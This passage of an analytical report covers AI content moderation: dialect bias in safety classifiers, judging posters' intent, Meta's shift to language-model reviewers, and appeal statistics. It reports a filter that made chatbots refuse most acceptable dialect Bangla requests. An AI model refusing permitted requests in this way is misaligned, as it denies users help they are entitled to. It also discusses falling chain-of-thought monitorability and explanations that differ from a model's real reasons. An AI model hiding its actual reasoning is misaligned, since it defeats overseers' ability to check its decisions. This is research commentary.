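| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both systems could hardly tell harmful Hindi from harmless. Given one hateful and one harmless Hindi sentence at random, each ranked the hateful one higher only 54% of the time. Native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 92% on the same sentences. Yet both systems had their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, so an audit of wrongful flags alone would suggest that they treated Hindi speakers best.

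The larger model widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. Across the nine other languages, the same ranking score averaged 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

These rates are far higher than users would see on ordinary posts, because the harmless sentences were chosen to resemble hate speech. The developers also built both systems to check requests to chatbots. The much stronger models that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95, but those scores are for English and don't show how well the models would do in Arabic or Hindi.

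A dialect of a less widely supported language may be even harder to judge. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for chatbots used in Bangla. With the filter in place, three of the chatbots, including Claude, refused 73.3% of acceptable requests written in dialect or colloquial Bangla. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 15 such requests, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Still, so many refusals suggest that the filter treated unfamiliar wording as a sign of danger.

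### How much of this is about intent

Most of these audits tested judgments of whether text was offensive, hateful or unsafe, so they provide little direct evidence of how models judge a poster's motive. The tests of reclaimed slurs are more relevant, because annotators had to decide whether a speaker was expressing pride or camaraderie. HateCheck's counterspeech is also relevant, since its quotations are harmless only because of their purpose. The smaller version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of that counterspeech in most of the languages.

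Dorn and colleagues studied writers' state of mind most directly. They collected tweets from Los Angeles and had people label the emotions in 875 of them. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only African American annotators fluent in the dialect. The researchers then asked language models to identify the emotions "intended by the author" and ran older emotion classifiers as well.

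GPT-4o-mini wrongly labeled tweets as angry 2.8 times as often when they had many features of the dialect as when they had few. It also failed to detect joy four times as often. SpanEmo, a popular older classifier, wrongly labeled 60% of the tweets with many dialect features as angry, compared with 25% of those with few. For anger, disgust and joy, the models' labels mostly matched outsiders' labels better than those of the dialect's speakers.

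The tweets that scored high for African American English probably also contained more swearing, because the researchers' measure of the dialect counted the n-word and some uses of "ass". But swearing influenced the models and the outsiders more than it influenced speakers of the dialect, which fits the idea that outsiders mistook friendly swearing for anger. Different standards among annotators are a less likely explanation, because speakers of the dialect generally reported more anger than outsiders did. That should have made false alarms about anger rarer in the tweets that only they labelled.

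A poster can be angry without meaning to provoke anyone, and the woman on the waiting list may be furious and entirely sincere. But a moderator that treats hostility as evidence of trolling will find more of it in a dialect it misreads as hostile, so these results give some reason to expect its errors under a rule against provocation to be unequal across dialects.

None of these studies rewrote a post in another dialect and asked a model whether its author was trolling or acting in bad faith. A researcher could do this at little cost by reusing posts with an assigned intent and having speakers of each dialect write the versions. Until then, researchers can only guess how large the gap between dialects is for rules about intent.

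### Telling the moderator who is speaking

If outsiders misread a dialect, telling them which dialect they are reading might help. Sap and colleagues tested this on people, with five annotators for each of 1,351 tweets. When annotators had no information about dialect or race, they said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when they saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions encouraged them to think about the author's likely race.

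The annotators became more lenient, but the experiment doesn't show that they became more accurate, because nobody established which tweets were actually offensive. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such hints can reinforce annotators' biases instead of suppressing them.

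Chance and Chang gave language models a similar hint. Their prompt with added definitions also told the models to assume that the poster belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur. This prompt helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but not Llama 3, and because it combined the definitions with the hint, we can't tell how much the hint contributed. On a real platform the assumption would often be false, and it would give an outsider who used a slur as abuse the benefit of the doubt.

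A filter can also score better just by becoming more lenient. ShieldGemma's F1 score for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when it became more tolerant of both reclaimed and derogatory posts. With such a filter, members of the community might have fewer of their own posts removed but see more abuse aimed at them.

Naming a speaker's group can also make a model more prejudiced. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that described someone as a dialect speaker with prompts that contained text in the dialect. The models were biased in both cases, but more so when the prompt described the person as a dialect speaker. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse for race, so an operator can't assume that a hint that reduces bias against one group will do the same for another.

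Haq and Saldías asked two open models to complete sentences about subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never when the request was written in African American English instead. The models were answering users rather than moderating posts, though an AI moderator might also become more cautious when a prompt mentions race.

An operator would also have to find out which group a poster belongs to. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) used a language model to estimate from tweets and profiles whether users were LGBTQ+, then used those estimates to help recognise reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The method did no better than a strong baseline. A platform that used it would also be storing guesses about its users' sexuality. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for moderation because it supports surveillance.

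### Changing what the model learns

Developers can try to remove the bias in training rather than tell a moderator which dialect a poster is using. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) trained classifiers to detect abuse while discouraging them from using signs of African American English. This suits a rule about content, under which dialect shouldn't matter, but under one about intent it could remove some of the evidence that an apparent insult is banter.

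Kim and colleagues removed the gap by retraining the type of model behind NSFW-T on equal numbers of examples from standard English and each of the five dialects. Most of the benefit came from this balance, and a more complicated training method that concentrated on the worst-served group added little. Developers who have only a few dialect examples can get a similar effect by repeating them during training. But GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the retrained filter might still misjudge prompts written by people who speak those dialects.

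For language models, the gains so far are small. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on material such as oral histories and grassroots publications. It wrongly labeled tweets rich in African American English as angry 2.6 times as often as other tweets, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini, and its average F1 score across emotions was slightly lower (0.56 against 0.59). Giving the models worked examples with explanations by speakers of the dialect barely changed overall scores, though the paper doesn't report whether it narrowed the gap between dialects.

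## What platform figures and appeals show about errors

The dialect audits used test sentences and, at most, a few thousand collected posts. A platform has a record of every post it removes, and the largest platforms publish some figures on how many removals were wrong. Some of these figures come from staff re-reviewing a sample of removed posts, and others count how often a platform reverses a removal after a user appeals. Both kinds of figure treat the second decision, made by someone applying the platform's rules, as the correct one. An appeal lets posters say what they meant, but nobody checks whether the second decision got their intent right.

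### Meta's switch to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside firms, such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), new tools that use large language models would take over much of the work. Meta (2026) promised to deploy the tools "over the next few years", and only once they consistently did better than its existing methods.

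By June the timetable looked much shorter. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI already handled half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. Hutchinson took this to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) drew on the same report but gave a narrower target of more than 90% of the review work for specific content formats. Informants said that Meta wanted to use the savings, which could reach billions of dollars, to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and cited better quality, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

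A target of automating 90% of tasks doesn't show whether people or AI will judge intent. The tenth left to people could include every post whose purpose is in doubt, or hardly any of them. Meta says that people will still make the most complex decisions, but its examples are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, not disputes over whether someone quoted a slur or meant it.

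Most of the early test results in the announcement concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. The new systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In one case, the AI stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looks harmless alone. The AI apparently judged that person's purpose well, but it had account data and a familiar pattern of fraud to work with. Account data like this would not reveal the motive of the man who posts about housing because he enjoys the argument, since he logs in normally to his own account.

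Meta also says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to slang and the code words of small subcultures. If so, they might avoid some of the errors that the dialect audits found. But the announcement doesn't include error rates for any language or dialect.

### Employees' complaints and Meta's reply

In November 2026, the Guardian published complaints from Meta employees about the new approach. They described "skeleton teams" after layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. They also said the automated tools handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*,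 quotes an employee who called human reviewers "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions". The employee said that even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help with a nuanced case.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people while finding 10% more violations. These were internal tests, and Meta did not define a mistake in its statement. If it means a wrongful removal, and human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, the AI would remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 correctly. Its precision would be about 92%, a modest improvement on the reviewers' 90%.

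Meta and its employees could both be right, because total mistakes can fall while mistakes in a small category rise. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes, 950 under content rules and 50 under intent rules. If an AI system doubled the intent mistakes to 100 but cut the content mistakes to 770, it would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. Employees who handle the nuanced cases would see the doubling. They might also be judging the system only by the cases that reach them, and they may judge it harshly because their colleagues have just lost their jobs.

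Meta has told the Oversight Board that it doesn't ask its human reviewers to infer a poster's intent, so they are an easy standard for AI to beat on that task. An AI system could outperform them under Meta's slur rule and still misjudge many posters who make their purpose clear without stating it outright.

Outside monitors have counted more account restrictions since the change. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can only count the cases it hears about, and it may be hearing about more of them because it has become better known. The tally also doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken a rule, or whether a language model made the decision.

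### How Meta estimates wrongful removals

Meta began publishing its overall precision in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also expressed these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which sounds far better because most posts never attract a moderator's attention. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongly removed posts on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, a total of about 53 million in three months.

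By mid-2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram's precision had risen while language models were spreading, but Meta had also been concentrating its enforcement on illegal and severe content. A platform that stops removing borderline posts can raise its precision without getting better at judging them. Precision can also drop suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

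To estimate precision, Meta samples removed posts and has people label each one again as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review the same post, with a third to break ties. Sampling has a big advantage over counting appeals because it can include posts by people who never appealed.

The reference label is the weakness, because the people who relabel posts apply Meta's policies too. If they read those policies as narrowly as the original reviewers did, they will repeat the same mistakes. Two reviewers agreed that the Argentine poem broke the rules before Meta's policy staff restored it. If the poem had turned up in a sample, a third reviewer who read the rules the same way would have recorded the removal as correct. This matters less for a ban on nudity, since a second look at the picture usually settles whether it breaks the rule.

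In its 2026 enforcement report, Meta credits language models with one specific improvement, in enforcing a content rule. After Meta used the models to close gaps in enforcement, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, an estimate of how much violating content remains, fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta had said in March that AI would help measure prevalence from the next report on. A model that enforces a rule and a model that measures the result could make the same errors, and neither enforcement nor measurement would then reveal them.

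### Figures sorted by subject

None of these figures separates intent rules from content rules. Meta sorts its data by policy area, such as violence and incitement or restricted goods, and one area can contain both kinds of rule. Under hateful conduct, a reviewer may remove a call to exclude an ethnic group without considering the poster's intent, and may also remove a reclaimed slur after misjudging why the speaker used it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts both removals in one total for hateful conduct. If users appeal and Meta restores the posts, it also counts both in one total for restored content.

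Another problem with calculating an overturn rate from those totals is that Meta restores posts both after appeals and when it notices a mistake itself. Dividing restored posts by appealed posts would therefore count some corrections that no user asked for.

Platforms now fill in a common European Union template, with data by content category, member state and month, and a separate section on complaints, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The European Commission says that people can now easily compare platforms in areas such as cyber violence, the protection of minors, and scams. But these categories also follow subject matter, so "cyber violence" could cover both a stalker's threat and a joke between friends that a moderator mistook for a threat.

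The error rate in one language or policy area can be far higher than the overall average. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. According to them, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. It isn't clear whether that means 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted or 77% of some test set, and the algorithms are older than today's language models. Still, a platform could have an error rate near that for Arabic posts about terrorism and an overall precision of 91%, if those posts made up a small share of removals.

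To publish a separate figure for intent rules, a platform would have to record whether each decision depended on the poster's purpose. When Meta explained a mistaken removal to the Oversight Board in 2022, its reviewers weren't recording their reasons. Moderating with language models could make such records easier to produce, because a model can write down a reason for every decision, although the stated reason may not be the real one.

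### Wrongful bans in 2026

A ban harms a user much more than the loss of one post does. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta told her it had flagged the accounts for deletion because she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts her case and several others from a New York Times investigation.

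Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened. If the hackers had posted the material, Meta would have been right to remove it but wrong to punish her. A moderator that looks only at content can't tell whether the account's owner or a hacker posted it.

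More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The number shows how widespread the dissatisfaction is, but not how many bans were wrong, since people can sign whether or not they deserved a ban.

Meta says its older tools, not the new ones, banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, these cases are poor evidence about language-model moderators. They are better evidence about appeals, because users couldn't get the mistakes corrected through the normal process, whichever tool made them.

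Sources differ on who now decides those appeals. Constantin writes that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to handle them, and later laid off thousands of people, including some who did this work. Meta wrote in its announcement that people will "continue to play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if, for example, software rejected most appeals and people saw the rest. In March 2026, Meta also reported that the Oversight Board would, for the first time, review Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

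### Appeal routes in the European Union

Because Hanson worked from Portugal, the EU's Digital Services Act gave her rights that a user in New York lacks. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, and it covers suspended accounts as well as removed posts. Constantin describes the refusal of Hanson's appeal as automated. If software alone decided it, Meta breached the article. If an employee approved a rejection that a model had drafted, it is less clear whether Meta did, because the article doesn't specify how closely a person must review a complaint.

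Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, even after the platform has called its own decision final. The body can't impose a binding settlement, so a platform may refuse to restore the account. The article also includes a rule about intent. Users who lose don't have to repay the platform's costs unless the body finds that they "manifestly acted in bad faith".

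One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it accepted disputes about removed posts, pages and groups, about suspended accounts, and about posts that platforms had left up.

The European Commission published overall figures on 17 February 2026, according to Pingen, in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Together with the first report from Appeals Centre Europe, they give three overturn rates:

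| Who decided | Period | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, on users' complaints | Two years to February 2026 | 30% of 165 million |
| Out-of-court bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe | November 2024 to August 2025 | More than 75% |

The first row means that platforms reversed their own decisions almost 50 million times. Most of these disputes were probably about the platforms' own rules, because the European Commission also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's terms and conditions. The mental elements in criminal law therefore come up far less often than private rules such as Meta's exception for slurs.

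The table doesn't establish that independent bodies find more errors because they judge better. People who appeal a second time may have stronger cases. Appeals Centre Europe also rules for the user by default when a platform doesn't send it the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. These defaults count toward its overturn rate but don't show whether the user broke a rule. If 40 of every 100 decisions were defaults and the Centre overturned 36 of the other 60, its overturn rate would be 76%, but only 60% among the disputes in which it saw the post.

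The Oversight Board's cases are even less typical. All five removals in its June 2026 decision on slurs were mistakes, but the Board chose those posts because they raised a difficult question.

### What an overturn rate hides

Even a high and carefully measured overturn rate shows very little about how often a platform removes posts wrongly. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15,000, for an overturn rate of 30%. Even if the platform decided every appeal correctly, so that exactly 15,000 of the appealed removals were wrong, the overall error rate depends on how many of the other 950,000 removals were wrong, and nobody has rechecked those.

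| Share of unappealed removals that were wrong | Wrongful removals in total | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 8% | 91,000 | 9.1% |
| 30%, as among the appeals | 300,000 | 30% |
| All | 965,000 | 96.5% |

An overturn rate of 30% is compatible with every row. The extremes are unrealistic, but the appeals alone can't rule them out. If the platform can also get appeals wrong, even the limits of 1.5% and 96.5% no longer hold.

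Meta's sampling method fills this gap, because reviewers look at removals whether or not anyone appealed. The second row roughly matches Meta's estimate that 9% of removals on Facebook are wrong. In that row, 91,000 people had a post wrongly removed. About one in six of them (15,000) got it back, and the other 76,000 never appealed.

People have many reasons not to appeal. They may not care about the post, may not know that they can complain, or may expect to lose. On r/pics, about 70% of banned users who had already written to the moderators gave up when a short form asked them for more. If people are less willing to appeal under some rules than others, comparing the overturn rates of those rules can be seriously misleading. Here is an invented example, in which the platform again decides every appeal correctly:

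| | Ban on phone numbers | Ban on trolling |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals by people who broke no rule | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals by people who broke the rule | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 25% |

The ban on trolling leads to four times as many wrongful removals as the ban on posting phone numbers, but half the overturn rate. Half of the people wrongly accused of posting a phone number appeal, because they expect to win, compared with only a tenth of those wrongly accused of trolling. Some real trolls also appeal for fun. An operator who compared the overturn rates might conclude that moderators were better at identifying trolling than phone numbers.

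The overturn rate is even more misleading if reviewers can't recognise a sincere appeal. If they believed only half of the 2,000 sincere people and still rejected every troll, the overturn rate for trolling would fall to 12.5%. The platform would look more accurate because its reviewers had wrongly rejected appeals from 1,000 people it had already misjudged.

### Rebutting a charge of bad motive

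The invented numbers are based on the assumption that people accused of trolling are pessimistic about appeals, and such people have good reason to be. If a forum removes the post by the woman on the waiting list because it supposedly contains a phone number, she can reply that the digits are her housing application number, and the reviewer can check this in a few seconds. If the forum removes her post as trolling, she has no similar evidence to offer, because a man who posts to start a row can also say that he was sincere.

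She could send the council's letter confirming her place on the list, but that would give a stranger private details about her housing. The letter would also prove only that she is waiting for a flat, and someone on the list can still post to provoke. If she loses patience and writes an angry appeal, a reviewer who already suspects her of trolling may take the anger as confirmation.

Hanson faced a charge of this kind, since fraud and deception imply that someone misled others on purpose. A teacher who sells online lessons can more easily show that the lessons exist than that she never meant to mislead a customer, especially if the platform doesn't say which post or payment it found suspicious.

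More detailed reasons, like those the Digital Services Act requires, would help her, but they would also help the bad-faith users that Techdirt worries about. One commenter on the Techdirt piece replied that a law that stops working when people know about it is a bad law. Another defended vague rules, arguing that precise ones invite people to hunt for loopholes.

The first reader's point is convincing for content rules. A troll who learns that the forum bans phone numbers and stops posting them has done what the rule was meant to achieve. But under an intent rule, a troll can learn which phrases moderators find suspicious, drop them and carry on trolling. Suppose a moderator tells everyone that "before we do" made the housing question look like provocation. Trolls read such notices closely and switch to "before me", while sincere people mostly don't read them and keep writing as before.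 The phrase could eventually become a sign of sincerity, and a moderator that still treated it as a sign of trolling would mostly punish sincere people.

The objection that explanations help bad-faith users find loopholes has some force for the intent rules under which posters most need an explanation. But withholding reasons also hurts many people who did nothing wrong. In the EU figures, platforms granted three in ten appeals. Techdirt doesn't estimate how many bad-faith users learn anything useful from an explanation, or how many would have found the loophole by trial and error.

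### Calls for outside scrutiny

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less psychological harm to human reviewers among the hoped-for benefits, and bias, invented facts and failures during crises among the risks. It also notes that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. All three rely on a difference between a post's literal meaning and what its author means, so they are close to the problem of judging intent.

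The Board asked the public how language models compare with older software and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, what users should learn about decisions and appeals, and how to audit the models. It did not ask for separate error rates for rules about intent, though answers about audits could propose them. CyberWell (2026), an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, stressed in its response the need to interpret posts in context.

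The inquiry may produce better evidence than anything Meta has published, because the Board has early access to Meta's new system. But that access is confidential, so outside researchers may not be able to check the Board's conclusions against the data.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, set out its position in July 2026 in the two articles by York and McSherry. In 2020, during the pandemic, the group argued that platforms should use automated moderation only temporarily. It now accepts that automation is permanent and asks under what conditions companies should use it. It acknowledges that AI can spare people from viewing horrific material, but says "the jury is still out" on whether AI will become more precise over time.

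The articles end with eight recommendations. Software should flag and prioritise posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Companies should regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data, and lawmakers should not force platforms to automate. The EFF also wants users to be able to add context to their appeals and human moderators to decide them promptly. This is stricter than Article 20, which allows software to take part in the decision as long as it doesn't decide alone.

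Platforms could more easily have people review appeals than first decisions. At a minute each, the 165 million EU appeals would have taken 2.75 million hours to review. Spread over two years, that is the work of fewer than 800 full-time reviewers across all the platforms. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,800. A minute is probably enough to check whether a string of digits is a phone number. To judge whether the woman on the waiting list was sincere, a reviewer would need to read the thread and her explanation, which might take more than five minutes.

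## Risks of leaving judgments about motive to AI

No platform can pay people to spend five minutes judging the motive behind every suspicious post, so language models will probably make most first decisions under intent rules. Their error rates are only part of the risk, and most of the other risks are worse under intent rules than under content rules because nobody can check a verdict about motive by looking at the post again.

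### Learning to predict removals

A model trained on past removals learns which posts moderators remove, not what posters meant. Suppose moderators of a town forum remove 300 questions about housing, 100 from trolls and 200 from sincere posters. A model that reproduced all the moderators' decisions would score 100% when tested against them, even though two-thirds of its removals would be wrong.

An AI moderator's decisions can become training data for later models. Suppose a model takes over moderation and removes 300 of the next 1,000 questions, including 200 that were sincere. If a tenth of the sincere posters appeal and win, the log will contain 20 corrections, and a new model trained on it would be trained to treat the other 180 sincere posts as violations. Wikimedia's Revert Risk models could develop a similar feedback loop.

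Testing may not reveal mistakes that an AI tool has learned from human moderators. Huang's *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), which draws on legal theory, points out that developers use moderators' decisions both to train AI tools and to evaluate them. Human supervision doesn't necessarily help either. In *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, Vargas Penagos (2024) warns that flawed human oversight can cause a system to repeat mistakes until they seem normal.

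A language model doesn't need to learn from past removals, because an operator can write the rule into the prompt. This makes the risk smaller than it was with older classifiers. But operators still need some way to choose between prompts, and the log of past removals is the most convenient. An operator who tries eleven prompts and keeps the one that best matches the log is again tuning the system to reproduce past removals.

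### Explanations that fit any decision

A language model can give a reason for every decision, but that reason may not be what led to the decision. Suppose a model removes the question by the woman on the waiting list because "before we do" resembles phrases that trolls use, but its stated reason is that she ignored the council notice at the top of the thread. She would then use her appeal to show that she had read the notice, which would not address why the model removed her question.

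Huang cites research in which users found models' explanations convincing, and other research in which a model, given a decision and the relevant rule, wrote a good explanation for it. Huang counts the ability to explain a given decision as a strength because it saves human moderators time. But a model that can justify someone else's decision could presumably justify a word filter's mistake just as fluently, so a good explanation is poor evidence of how the decision was made. The models in Chance and Chang's test likewise changed their explanations more readily than their decisions.

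Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can become less useful to readers from one generation of models to the next, even though it might seem a more honest record than an explanation written afterwards. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter written after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention a drop in "CoT monitorability" in the company's Astra-class models. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing. The letter doesn't give the size of the drop and isn't about moderation, but it is a reason not to assume that a stronger model's reasoning will be a better guide to its decisions.

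People also invent reasons after the fact, but a model's explanation is easier to test. An operator can change "before we do" to "before me" and run the model again with everything else the same. If the decision changes, the phrase mattered, regardless of the explanation. This test wouldn't work on a human reviewer, who would remember the first version.

### One misreading on every platform

If several platforms use the same model, it may misjudge the same poster's intent on all of them. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this risk mathematically in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their work, institutions that share a model make perfectly correlated errors.

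Suppose a million sincere people each post the same thing on five platforms, and each platform wrongly flags 5% of them.

| | Five independent moderators | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags in total | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| People flagged at least once | About 226,000 | 50,000 |
| People flagged on all five platforms | Fewer than 1 | 50,000 |

If five platforms share one model, the number of mistakes is the same as with separate models, but the shared model concentrates them on 50,000 people, who have nowhere else to go. A troll who finds a wording that gets past the model can also use it on all five platforms.

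Buying models from different companies may not restore much variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research supporting the "component sharing hypothesis" that organisations using the same underlying model or training data tend to exclude the same people. Wang and Song's tests also suggest this, since several models with different names excused a threat against a woman as a personal quarrel.

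Raghavan has since co-written a defence of shared models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the common objections fail and that the remaining ones aren't decisive. They doubt that using one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. Their examples are hiring, lending and criminal justice, but part of the defence carries over to moderation. Human moderators' errors aren't independent either, because outsiders tend to misread a dialect in the same way, so the first column of the table makes them look better than they are. Platforms also write different rules and prompts, so the second column is too pessimistic. In the example, a shared model also leaves 176,000 more people with no wrongful flag at all. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to lose five posts than one, and being excluded from every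 platform is probably more than five times as bad as losing one post.

### Whose speech counts as sincere

Whoever trains a model or writes its instructions has some say over which speakers it trusts. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tests this fairly directly by giving models the same jokes, swapping the identities of the speaker and the listener, and comparing how malicious the models thought the speaker was. GPT-4o and Gemini were fairly even-handed about jokes that mentioned no group. When a joke targeted a group, their judgments depended much more on who told it, even though neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to that group.

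Political bias is harder to pin down, because the best experiments measure something close to attributed motive rather than motive itself. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, told open models to adopt the personas of people with strong political views and then classify posts. One test used 688 Reddit posts that annotators had labelled as hateful towards a political group. Llama 3.1 70B flagged these shares of them:

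| Target of the post | With left-wing personas | With right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The model's judgments favored whichever side its assigned persona was on. Yet on a general set of hate speech, its accuracy was 78.3% with personas and 78.0% without, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the bias. A platform is unlikely to tell its moderator to be a partisan, but the experiment shows that a short passage in a prompt, which users never see, can determine which side the model's judgments favor.

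Models can also favor one political side without being told to. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, had simulated users argue with four open models. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. After statistical adjustment, the models accepted the left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than the right-wing users'. People checked that the arguments were of comparable quality, but the arguments weren't identical, so some of the gap may reflect better arguments from the left-wing users.

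Rejecting an argument is also different from calling its author insincere. A moderator that judges a view unreasonable might be more likely to judge anyone who holds it insincere, but the experiment didn't test that. If that were true, these models would be more likely to judge a question about immigrants and housing insincere when it came from a right-wing poster than from a left-wing one.

The political lean depended on the training text. When Elbouanani and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B extra training on political articles from Wikipedia, it favoured left-wing users over right-wing ones by 13.1 points. With matching articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, it favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points. A developer could use this method to remove a bias or to introduce one, and users would have trouble telling which had happened.

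Models used to check other models for bias may share a bias themselves. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three models from different companies scored answers for political lean. A clearly left-wing answer averaged 50.1 and a clearly right-wing one −62.3, but an answer written to be balanced averaged 15.5, somewhat to the left. The three judges agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91) despite this apparent skew, so agreement between models is weak evidence of neutrality. However, the balanced answer may itself have leaned slightly left.

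Models may also judge motives too favourably in general. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) studied how models represent motive internally, using descriptions of the same events with four different motives. Its title gives the main result. The researchers caution that their measure may not capture everything a model represents about motive. If the pattern holds for moderation, AI moderators would miss more trolls and make fewer false accusations, though a model could judge posters too favourably on average and still be too harsh on one group.

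Human moderators have politics too, and a forum's users can rarely find out what they are, whereas anyone with access to a model can test it for bias by swapping the political sides in thousands of posts and comparing its judgments. The wide reach of a model's judgments is a harder problem. Migliarini and colleagues found that people on X often call on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political arguments. One user asked it to choose between three Nigerian presidential candidates, and it favoured Peter Obi. Other users could read and dispute that answer, but when a moderator removes a post, there is usually no debate.

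### Fewer people to notice mistakes

In the Reddit logs, people restored many comments that bots had wrongly removed. As companies such as Meta cut review staff, fewer people will be available to correct such mistakes.

A small team can still measure a model's overall error rate. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a day, about 10% of them wrong, and the remaining staff recheck 1,000 at random. They can estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. But if the model wrongly removes 500 posts a day in one dialect, the staff will see one of those posts about every two days, and they may not recognise the mistake if nobody left on the team knows the dialect. Thousands of reviewers in many countries would have come across the problem by accident.

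The remaining reviewers can also be overwhelmed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group assigned to search through millions of ChatGPT messages that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

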